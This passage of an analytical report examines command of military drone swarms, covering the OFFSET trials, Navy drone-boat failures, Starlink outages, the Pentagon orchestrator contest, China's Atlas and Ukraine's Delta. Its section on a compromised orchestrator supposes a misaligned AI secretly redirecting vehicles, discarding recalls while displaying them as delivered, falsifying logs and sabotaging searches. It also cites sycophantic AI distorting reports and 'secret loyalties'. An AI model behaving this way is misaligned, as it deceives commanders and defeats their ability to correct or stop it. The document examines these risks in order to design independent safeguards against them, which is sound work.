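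The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. On the day visitors attended, the commander had 91 physical vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at once. Simulated vehicles were easier to manage because they never blocked one another. CCAST set out 140 physical vehicles for its final shift, but that shift had two commanders.

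RISE's 174 vehicles were all physical and formed the largest physical fleet under one person's control, but Taranta and colleagues did not measure the operator's workload. The best evidence on workload comes from a different system.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but they set no pass mark and give no mission scores. Success mainly meant a commander could keep deploying vehicles and working towards the day's goals. For the visitors' day, the goal was to launch every working vehicle and keep the swarm busy for half an hour.

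RISE's results were also strongest in surveillance. In one run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found 600 tags in about 20 minutes. But its ground robots could not navigate accurately enough to enter buildings by themselves, so the team mostly took part in the first phase of the mission, searching the town. The trials are good evidence that one trained person can direct a large search, but weaker evidence that one person could direct an assault.

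The person giving the swarm its orders relied on many others to keep it running. RISE's operator took directions from a swarm commander, and an engineer monitored the vehicles and the network. A field operations officer led eight or nine people who moved, repaired and watched over the vehicles. CCAST also needed people to change batteries and act as safety spotters.

Changes in swarm size may also affect workload. At Fort Campbell, the number of active vehicles changed constantly because many drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes and tags neutralized others. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested such changes with 34 people recruited online in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. The participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload.

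Several participants described relief when the swarm shrank. But after it shrank by two drones, participants tended to report a workload equal to or higher than that of people who had already been watching the smaller number. After it grew by two, they tended to report a workload equal to or lower than that of people who had already been watching the larger number. When the swarm changed by eight or more drones, these differences disappeared, but participants became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

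Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually where possible, but the effects were modest and the participants only watched the drones. In a real swarm, software could do most of this monitoring while the commander spent more time giving orders and solving problems.

### Who could redirect the fleets

In both systems, someone with access to one interface could have redirected most or all of the fleet. An intruder at CCAST's interface could have ordered every connected vehicle to a new location, and the dispatcher would have passed on the order. The vehicles would then have planned their own routes, so the intruder would not have had to steer them.

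RISE's mesh would not have prevented this either. It removed the base station as a choke point, but the vehicles still received their tasks from PyC2, which took its orders from the operator's interface. The mesh might have helped an intruder by carrying false orders to vehicles that a base station could not reach because they were behind buildings.

Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could command the swarm if PyC2 failed. They planned to run it on the vehicles themselves. This would make the swarm harder to disable, but an attacker could take it over just as easily if every copy still accepted orders from the same interface.

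At an earlier exercise, they had also tried replacing PyC2's bidding with a system from Heron Systems, in which the drones ran the auctions themselves. A drone could then take on a task without a direct link to the operator, as long as it could communicate with other drones. This decentralized the division of tasks, but the operator still chose the mission.

An intruder could also have redirected the vehicles by changing the software. During the exercise, the RISE team reprogrammed drones with low batteries to land near a recovery point marked by the operator instead of at the nearest clear spot. It wrote and tested the change in two hours and used it the same day with more than 70 drones. Someone with access to PyC2 could have made a similar change to send those drones elsewhere when their batteries ran low. The team could update the software on 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes, so a malicious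 update could have spread just as quickly.

The people around the operator provided one safeguard. RISE's commander and engineer had their own screens and might have noticed vehicles going the wrong way, but only if the screens were up to date. The CCAST commander said the team was "flying blind" during one shift, when the position data fell at least half a minute behind while the team continued to send out vehicles.

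The limits on where RISE's vehicles could go offered less protection. The operator could draw no-go zones around trees and other obstacles, and PyC2 planned routes that avoided these zones. But the operator drew them in the same interface used to give orders, so an intruder with access to it could have removed them. The geofence in Orlando had a similar weakness.

RISE had one safeguard that was independent of the mesh. The operator could use a separate radio channel to order all the drones to land and switch off their motors. This could have stopped the drones even if an intruder had controlled the mesh, but it would not have stopped the 90 ground robots.

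## Navy drone-boat tests: when a shared link or shared software fails

When CCAST's base station failed during the OFFSET trials, the team could restart it because they owned the equipment. The fleets of drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in 2025 depended on outside companies. They were linked by a commercial satellite network, and their control software came from two competing suppliers.

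The tests were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones. One of the boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot vessel made by BlackSea Technologies that looks like a speedboat without seats. A rival company, Saronic, makes a similar boat called the Corsair. Reuters reported that the Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, whereas Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled. The defence companies Anduril and L3Harris supplied the software. L3Harris (2024) said its system would be able to operate hundreds or thousands of vehicles at once.

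### When Starlink went down

The Navy's operators reached the boats through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen boats floating off the coast and halted the test for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Both are cited in a Reuters investigation that Marine Link published as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The investigation gives only the month, but heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August. Combs (2025) reported in *Starlink users around the world report connectivity problems* that users worldwide lost their connections that day. The cause was still unclear at the time of that report.

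Problems with Starlink had disrupted earlier tests. In April, it performed poorly when the Navy ran several boats and flying drones together, because controlling them all used so much data. A Navy safety report on those tests also identified problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. More dropouts followed in the weeks before the August outage, and their causes were not immediately clear.

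In August, only SpaceX could restore the link. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network, but none of them kept this test running. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute think tank, thinks the risk is worth taking because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere.

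More is known about an outage on 24 July, when Starlink's network of thousands of satellites lost service in every region at the same moment, for two and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) inferred that the fault was in the control plane, the central software that assigns users' terminals to satellites and routes their traffic. If some satellites had broken down, the trouble would have moved from region to region as they passed overhead, because each satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes.

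SpaceX's explanation is consistent with this. Michael Nicolls, a vice president at Starlink, blamed a failure of "key internal software services", according to Pakistan Today's *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage* (2025). ThousandEyes also cites an industry report that SpaceX traced the problem to a software upgrade on its ground computers. Starlink's satellites are spread around the world but controlled centrally, so having more of them overhead did not help.

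The July outage also hit the Ukrainian army, which uses thousands of Starlink terminals for battlefield communications and some drone operations. At 10:41 p.m. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Service returned at about 1:05 a.m. During the outage, crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*).

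Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that units that depend on the internet lose nearly all their ability to fight when it fails. He wanted local communication systems that work without the internet, and Brovdi called for a wider mix of connections. A second link would help in such an outage only if it did not depend on Starlink's control plane.

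### When the software failed

In May 2025, more than a dozen boats idled during a test of Anduril's Lattice, a program that coordinates and directs many uncrewed vehicles. They idled automatically because they weren't following their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

Anduril appears to have confirmed the main facts. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that several uncrewed boats needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. The company gave no date, but the description fits the May test. Anduril argued that large exercises are the right place to find such faults because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also suggested that its competitors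 were behind the critical press reports.

The boats may have stopped by design. If a boat isn't carrying out its orders, its software may be unable to identify whether the fault is in the orders, the program or the steering, and idling is a cautious response in each case. But all the boats used Lattice, so one software fault could stop them together.

Neither account makes clear whether a central program sent bad orders or each boat's own copy of the software had the same defect. Engineers can fix a central program once for all the boats, but if the defect is in every copy, they have to update each boat, which may mean towing it in first.

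A month later, on 23 June, support vessels were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor when one of the drones accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command responsible for information warfare systems blamed an "inadvertent command" that had turned on the engine, but did not answer a question about whether it came from a person or a malfunction.

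Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), attributes the incident to an operator's mistake. The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned off their autonomy mode, which was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a message that released one boat's safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode, L3Harris's software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to its towboat.

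The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat overturned and threw its captain into the water. It then turned back and advanced quickly, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain had no way to take control of it. A second captain steered a boat in between, and a third pulled the first from the water three minutes after the drone had started moving.

L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software problems, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software, had also contributed to the accident.

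The operator sent one message to release the lock, and the software on board then chose the course and steered the boat. An intruder who could send the same message to every boat might have set them all moving, but without choosing where they went.

Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands. Unlike Orlando's geofence, the button is an independent safeguard, because nobody can operate it by radio. The boats now also clearly display which mode they are in, so people nearby know whether the software could start the engine.

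### Stopping, continuing or returning

Stopping a boat can also be dangerous. During another test in July, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other was BlackSea's.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its software. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, and Reuters does not connect the stall with a lost link. But a boat that stops because it lost contact could be hit in the same way.

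Designers have to choose a boat's response to lost contact in advance, because operators cannot send it instructions afterwards. There are three basic options.

| Response to losing contact | Main risks | What someone who can cut the link gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The boat drifts, blocks others and is easy to attack or seize | The power to halt the fleet |
| Continue with the last order | Nobody can correct or cancel the order | The power to prevent a recall |
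| Return to a set point | The boat abandons its mission and may lead an enemy to its base | The power to send the fleet back |

Reuters does not report how the Navy had programmed the boats in the August test. They may have stopped because they lost contact, or they may already have been waiting for orders.

Stopping when the link fails makes most sense in a test near a harbour, where crews can collect the boats. It would be a poor choice in a war over Taiwan, because China could halt the whole fleet by jamming its link. Boats that carried on without a link would be harder to stop, but they might attack a target after their commander had tried to call them off.

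That risk has become more pressing since 2025. Manson writes that at the time of the June accident, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. At the 2026 Rim of the Pacific naval exercise, the Navy used GARCs running Lattice as one-way attack drones against a retired warship, according to Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026).

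Designers can also combine the options. A boat might wait ten minutes for the link to return and then head for a meeting point. Or it might continue a search without contact but hold its fire until a commander approves an attack. The second rule limits the harm a boat can do on outdated orders, but it lets an enemy prevent an attack by jamming the link that carries the approval.

### Cutting a link and giving an order

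The outages in July and August 2025 appear to have been accidents, but SpaceX can also cut off users deliberately. In September 2022, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to three people familiar with the command who spoke to Reuters (republished in Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units lost the connection that helped them aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

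By 2026 SpaceX was deciding which troops on the same battlefield could use Starlink. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, and by the end of 2025 they had attached some to drones that could strike targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). SpaceX couldn't turn off Starlink along the whole front because Ukrainian troops relied on it too, so Ukraine drew up a list of approved terminals and SpaceX could block the rest. On 5 February, Ukraine announced that the Russians had lost access, according to The Washington Times (2026).

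bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said the block had disrupted Russian command and led to fewer attacks in some areas. The size of the effect is uncertain because the claim comes from one unnamed source on one side of the war. The block shows that a link provider can disconnect one group of users while leaving others nearby connected. A provider could presumably do the same to part of a drone fleet.

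None of these reports describes SpaceX sending orders to the drones. A fleet's operators can prevent a link provider from doing so by authenticating their messages. The command software uses a secret key to calculate a code from each order and attaches the code to the order. The boat, which also holds a key, checks that the two match. If a provider changes "go north" to "go south", it cannot calculate a matching code without the secret key, so the boat rejects the order.

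Even with authentication, the provider can still influence the boats. Suppose the operators send 24 boats to patrol a strait and later order them home. The provider could deliver the first order and block the second, and boats programmed to continue without contact would stay in the strait. It could also record a genuine order and send it again the next day, and the boats would obey it unless they check a serial number or time on each message. The provider can only block or repeat orders that the operators have given, so it cannot pick a new destination.

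This limit does not apply to command software such as Lattice, because the boats accept its orders as genuine. A fault in the software can stop the boats, as in May, and an intruder who controlled it could send them elsewhere. Authentication would not help, because the intruder's orders would carry valid codes. The boats would need another check, such as a boundary on where they can go that the command software cannot change.

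The May failure does not prove that such a takeover would have worked. A software error can stop a fleet, but redirecting one requires orders that the boats can carry out and that pass any other checks. Nobody redirected a fleet in any of the reported Navy failures. The closest case was the June accident, in which a single boat moved in a way nobody had chosen.

Using more than one supplier can limit the damage. On the day of the June accident, some GARCs ran Anduril's software and others ran L3Harris's, so an intruder in one company's system would not automatically have controlled the other's boats. That protection disappears if the Navy uses a single program to command both systems.

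## The Pentagon's orchestrator and China's Atlas: one operator for a whole fleet

The Pentagon is now looking for an orchestrator, a single program that turns a commander's general instruction into specific orders for many different vehicles from many manufacturers. One person could then direct aircraft, boats and ground robots together. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which had paused L3Harris's contract after the boat accidents, opened a contest to build one. It is running the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work. The prizes total up to $100 million, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

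Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to buy more drones, missed a key delivery goal in August 2025, and American commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone the way Ukrainian units do, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. In earlier Navy trials of group control, about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres, or drones flew choreographed ones.

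China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large defence manufacturer, says its Atlas system already lets one operator control 96 drones. State television showed Atlas in March 2026.

### A contest in sprints

Companies had 12 days to apply for the American contest. Those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days, and harder stages were to follow over the next six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. Companies that fail a stage, or "sprint", drop out, while strong performers can move straight to a contract. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. It will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

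Most public information about the entrants comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with two defence companies that the Pentagon selected. The Decoder names Applied Intuition as an OpenAI partner in the contest. Google's proposal also succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), which cites records of the review. Anthropic applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

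Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are also competing. SpaceX already runs Starlink, the link that failed in the Navy's tests. If it supplied the orchestrator, its software would also write the fleet's genuine orders. Authenticating messages would then protect the fleet from SpaceX only if someone else inspected that software and controlled its updates.

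### From a spoken order to moving vehicles

Suppose a commander has four drones and three boats to search 40 kilometres of coast. The commander says, "Search from the harbour to the lighthouse. Check fast boats first. Keep radio silence, stay out of the fishing ground and report back in 15 minutes." AI Spectrum India, a trade site that summarizes the contest's requirements, gives a similar example.

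The orchestrator first has to recognize the operator's commands, which the Defense Innovation Unit wants it to accept by speech, text and touch. Breaking Defense expects speech to be the hardest, because the software has to work in the noise of a battle.

Next, the orchestrator has to determine what the commander wants. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in the official announcement that commanders should be able to state the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities. In the coastal search, the effect is a completed search, the priority is fast boats, and the constraints are the radio silence and the fishing ground. According to AI Spectrum India, the software must put all this into one command format for all types of vehicle.

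This order contains a conflict, because a drone cannot keep radio silence and also report back by radio in 15 minutes. The orchestrator could prompt the commander to decide which requirement matters more, or it could select one itself and so set part of the mission.

One sample order in the contest guidance leaves even more open. It tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless "a threat crosses Line Bravo", but it does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line. Another sample order, to put craft 1 to 5 in a diagonal line, leaves the software much less to interpret.

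The orchestrator then divides the work. It might give each drone ten kilometres of coast, which the drone could cover in ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, and hold the boats back to inspect what the drones find. The Pentagon has not published a method for assigning these tasks. A central planner could assign them, as CCAST's dispatcher did, or the vehicles could bid for them. NextGenDefense reports that the software must combine data to coordinate the entire fleet, which would be simplest with a central planner.

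Different types of vehicle need different kinds of orders, such as a height and a list of waypoints for a drone, or a heading and speed for a boat. AI Spectrum India reports that the orchestrator will select actions from "platform playbooks", which are presumably lists of the manoeuvres each type of vehicle can perform.

A careful design would show the commander the plan before sending it. Donovan said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance requires a realistic display of which vehicles are in contact, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Neither statement requires the orchestrator to wait for the commander's approval. AI Spectrum India reports that the software must also keep logs for later review.

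| Step | In the coastal search | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the order | Turn the commander's speech into text | Defense Innovation Unit |
| Extract aims and limits | Record the area, the priority, the deadline and the two constraints | Defense Innovation Unit; common format from AI Spectrum India |
| Divide the work | Give each drone ten kilometres | Official requirement to coordinate the fleet; method inferred |
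| Write orders for each vehicle | Waypoints for drones, headings for boats | AI Spectrum India for playbooks; contents inferred |
| Confirm | Show the plan and wait for approval | Inferred |
| Keep logs | Store the words, the plan and the orders | AI Spectrum India; contents inferred |

The orchestrator must also keep working when its link breaks. The guidance says it may eventually have to run near the vehicles, without access to the cloud, and Breaking Defense expects it to adapt its plan when it cannot reach a human. During that time, the software would be the highest authority the vehicles could reach.

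### Translating an order

Language models could handle much of the first two steps. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to its weapons or have authority over targets. Defence officials also want to restrict generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour, according to The Decoder.

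This restriction removes some dangers. A model that only translates does nothing until a commander speaks, and it cannot send the drones anywhere on its own if the rest of the software works as intended. But the later steps treat its translation as the commander's order. If the model leaves out the instruction to avoid the fishing ground, the planner will include that area in the search, and every vehicle assigned there will enter it.

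The commander could catch this error by reading the translated order before it goes out. Ordinary software, not the language model, should produce this text from the digital instructions. Otherwise the text the commander reads could differ from the order the model passes to the planner.

A demonstration can also leave it unclear whether a human or a drone chose the targets. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a test called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three expendable ones against three simulated tanks. The narrator said the leader would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the human chose the tanks and the leader then found them with its camera.

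### What Atlas showed

The main public description of Atlas is *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The system has a command vehicle, a support vehicle and a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, which carries 48 fixed-wing drones. Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds and needs about two minutes and 20 seconds to launch them all. According to CCTV, one operator can control 96 drones, which would require two launch vehicles.

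The demonstration used three similar-looking targets on a test range, one of them representing an enemy command vehicle. CCTV reports that Atlas scouted the area, identified the command vehicle by itself and launched a swarm of drones, which locked on to the vehicle and hit it. Zhang Wei, an engineer, said on camera that the swarm had identified the target and would strike it, both autonomously. An operator appears in the footage, but CCTV does not mention anyone approving the strike.

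The operator's side can choose which drones to launch and in what order. For instance, reconnaissance drones might go first, or electronic warfare drones might suppress the enemy before the attack. In flight, the drones are said to share information, keep formation, correct for gusts and avoid one another.

The clip lasts 79 seconds, includes an animation and shows a drone hitting one target. CCTV does not report how many drones took part. The clip is reasonable evidence that the launcher works and that a drone can hit a target on a range, but it does not show one person managing 96 drones through a mission.

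The three types of vehicle suggest hierarchical control, with orders passing from the command vehicle to the launch vehicles and on to the drones, but CCTV's description does not settle this. Control would be hierarchical if each launch vehicle, or a lead drone, directed its own group of 48. An intruder in one group's controller could then redirect half the fleet. But the launch vehicles may have no role after launch. In that case, the command vehicle may direct all 96 drones itself, or it may set a goal that the drones divide up among themselves. Under any of these arrangements, someone who controlled the command vehicle could probably give the whole fleet a new target while the vehicle was in contact with the drones.

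In a state television video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC's engineers claim that the drones still know how to complete the mission together "even with zero signal". If this is true, an attack would continue under jamming, and the operator would be unable to call it off. The claim is vague about whether the drones have lost contact only with the operator or also with one another. If they can still reach one another, they could redistribute the work when one is shot down. Otherwise, they would have to rely on a plan made in advance or on watching one another.

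CETC has been more modest elsewhere. In September 2026 its research institute wrote that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature and says they can already reassign tasks and recover from losses. But it says coordination between air, ground and sea vehicles is unfinished and Chinese manufacturers lack common standards for connecting their systems. It also complains of duplicated projects and hype. These admissions are more credible than the maker's praise for its own product, although the institute may also be making a case for more research money.

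The Pentagon's orchestrator is supposed to command the mixed fleets that CETC finds difficult. Atlas can use drones from one maker that are designed to work together, while the orchestrator has to handle vehicles that differ in speed, sensors and command formats.

### One soldier and 200 drones

A larger Chinese figure, one soldier for more than 200 drones, comes from a test by a military university, not from Atlas. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), that the National University of Defense Technology ran the test and that CCTV showed it on 20 January 2026. The software reportedly divided up the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, adds that the fixed-wing drones took off from several vehicles. NDTV also reports the test, but all these accounts rely on CCTV,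 so they do not confirm one another.

The number is plausible. RISE's operator commanded 174 real vehicles in 2021, though only 84 of them flew, and a single crew flies thousands of drones in drone shows.

The soldier's role is much less clear. The reports do not describe how often the soldier had to step in, how many people prepared the drones, or what happened when some failed. OFFSET's researchers measured their commanders' workload, but no comparable measurement supports the Chinese figure.

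At least six European companies have tested systems that let one person control 18 drones, according to a report in The Times relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti. The same report says that American contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100 vehicles, and that the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500.

| System | Vehicles per operator | Source of the figure |
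|---|---|---|
| Six European companies' systems | 18 | The Times, relayed by Vesti |
| Atlas | Up to 96 | Maker and state television |
| RISE at Fort Campbell, 2021 | 174 | The developers' published paper |
| National University of Defense Technology test | More than 200 | State television |

These ratios can't be used to rank the systems, because "control" covers very different jobs. Someone who checks a camera picture and approves each attack may struggle with 18 drones. Someone who only chooses a target area and presses a launch button could handle 200. A useful comparison would be how many decisions each system leaves to its software when the operators have the same mission.

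### Who may decide in the Chinese military

Drones that choose their own tasks fit awkwardly into the PLA, where officers often have to ask permission. Each unit has a Communist Party committee that supervises its important decisions and a political commissar who shares responsibility with the commander. Since 30 July 2026, the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has run at least four articles supporting more freedom for frontline commanders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws partly on the South China Morning Post.

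The July article argued that scattered units without live orders must decide for themselves how to carry out their superior's intent. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval level by level. They also warned that large, fixed command posts are easy to find and hit. They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again when the situation calms.

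Two air force researchers, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, described a more precise rule in November. They wrote that Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority.

The articles are opinion pieces rather than orders, and the freedom they discuss is for officers, not machines. Shi and Zhao would still keep larger operations under central command. American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide even this much, DroneXL reports. PLA Daily has also long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders, a promise the military may no longer be able to keep, according to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

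Writing either of these rules into a swarm's software would create a new way to influence the swarm. Under Shi and Zhao's rule, someone could widen the software's authority at a time they chose by faking a sudden threat. The Delta rule is harder to abuse this way because a superior fixes the area and the authority in advance. An intruder would have to change the boundary or lure the drones into attacking the wrong thing inside it.

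### The case for one commander

Central command has advantages, including some for safety. If one person orders a search, every vehicle works from the same version of the order. If the commander learns that the boats offshore are carrying refugees, one message can call off the whole fleet, whereas a recall sent to 100 pilots has to reach them all, and any of them might misunderstand or ignore it. An investigator can also later ask one person why they gave an order. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich made a similar argument for keeping a human commander able to understand and override the machines.

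These benefits depend on the software between the commander and the fleet. The vehicles receive only the orchestrator's translation of the commander's intent. A recall works only if the orchestrator sends it, and an investigator needs logs that nobody has altered.

Central command also reduces the number of people who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, points out that people who seize power have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers. AI systems that replaced those soldiers would remove this obstacle. The report also warns of "secret loyalties", where someone builds or alters an AI system to covertly serve them. Its argument concerns military AI in general, but it applies directly to an orchestrator. Many pilots would have to agree to carry out an illegal order with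 100 piloted drones, but with an orchestrator only one commander would have to agree, or nobody if someone had tampered with the system.

The OFFSET trials suggest that people would keep some of this power for now. A field crew like RISE's could refuse to prepare another launch, but it could do much less about vehicles that had already left.

### What a compromised orchestrator could do

The orchestrator searching the coast could stop following its commander's wishes if an intruder took it over or if it were misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend. In either case, the vehicles would still accept its orders.

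Misuse of the orchestrator would be hardest to notice if it changed the plan only slightly. For example, the orchestrator could send the drone with the worst camera to the stretch of coast where smugglers are landing. The commander would see a complete search that found nothing, and even an expert might blame bad luck or poor planning.

The orchestrator could also redirect the whole fleet at once. After the commander approved the search, it could send all seven vehicles to a different port. Each order would carry a valid code, so authentication would not stop the orders.

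Meanwhile, the commander's screen could show the vehicles moving along the coast as planned. If the commander grew suspicious and ordered them home, the orchestrator could discard the recall and show it as delivered. Its logs could record a normal search.

A milder form of this deception can occur without an intruder. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily described AI models altering facts to match their users' biases as a "severe threat". A commander who expected an empty coast might receive a report that played down a doubtful sighting. The orchestrator would still be following orders, but the commander would base the next order on false information.

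The published material on the contest and on Atlas describes no such incident. What a compromised orchestrator could do would depend on which commands the vehicles accept and on what other people can see.

### Checks outside the orchestrator

The most direct check is a limit stored on each vehicle. Before launch, a separate team could load a boundary around the 40 kilometres of coast, and each vehicle would reject any order to leave it, including the trip to the other port. This would work only if the orchestrator could not change the boundary, for instance if changing it required a cable or a key that the orchestrator did not have. Orlando's geofence and RISE's no-go zones did not meet this condition, because the same interface controlled both the routes and the limits.

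Playbooks could provide a second limit. If a boat accepts only a short list of manoeuvres, the orchestrator cannot make it do anything else. The list would have to be stored on the boat, because a compromised orchestrator could bypass its own copy.

Neither limit prevents harm inside the permitted area. The orchestrator could still send all three boats at a fishing vessel near the harbour. If the boats were armed, requiring separate approval to use force would help. Each weapon would need a second code, issued by a person outside the orchestrator's network and valid for only one target and a few minutes. That person would need to see the target through the boat's own camera, over a connection that the orchestrator could not alter. Otherwise the orchestrator could label the fishing vessel as an enemy craft, and the person could issue a valid code for attacking it.

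This check would slow an attack, and an enemy could block it by jamming. A commander might therefore approve attacks in advance for a whole area, as in the Delta rule that Xu and Feng describe. The orchestrator could then choose any target in that area until the approval expired, so it would be important to keep the area small and the time limit short.

A separate way to stop the vehicles would protect the operator's ability to recall them. RISE had one for its drones, a radio channel outside the mesh that could make them land. A mixed fleet would need an equivalent for every type of vehicle, including boats, which have their own dangers when stopped. Somebody would also have to notice the problem, which requires position data that does not pass through the orchestrator.

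Independent logs could supply the evidence. Each vehicle would record the orders it received and the route it took, a separate device would record the commander's words, and a team that did not run the orchestrator would compare them. If the team got the logs only after the vehicles returned, it would discover the misuse too late to stop it. With some of the data arriving live, the team could see within minutes that the commander had ordered a search of the coast while seven vehicles were heading for another port, and use the separate channel to stop them.

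## Ukraine: many pilots and small swarms

Most of Ukraine's combat drones have one pilot each and no orchestrator. The pilot usually works with a small crew, and the crew's unit decides where it operates. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a common type of attack drone, steers by live video from its camera. The video and steering commands travel over a link between the two, so a commander who wants to redirect the drone normally has to tell the pilot.

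The number of flights makes central control hard. In September 2026, Ukrainian troops entered more than 1.8 million mission results in the Delta system, or about 60,000 a day, according to bigmir)net's *У DELTA зафіксували понад три млн місій з ураження цілей* (2026). A single headquarters that approved each mission would have had to make a decision every 1.4 seconds.

The September total measures activity better than success, because it counts mission results, which need not be hits. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026) reports that troops recorded just over 200,000 drone hits in June, or about 6,600 a day. The September total is nine times as large, but more units may have started entering their results by then.

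Commanders keep some authority by assigning areas to units, and they can delegate the power to strike within them, a practice two Chinese air force researchers described in PLA Daily. Crews then find and choose targets in those areas.

### What Delta can order

Delta is a set of military programs built around a shared digital map. A unit that spots a Russian gun can mark it on the map for others to see. One module, Mission Control, records the drone crews' missions, according to РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026).

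A crew can learn of a target through Delta, but someone in the crew still has to fly the drone there. Delta is not part of the link between an FPV pilot and the drone, so it cannot steer the drone. The pilot can turn away if the target looks wrong on camera.

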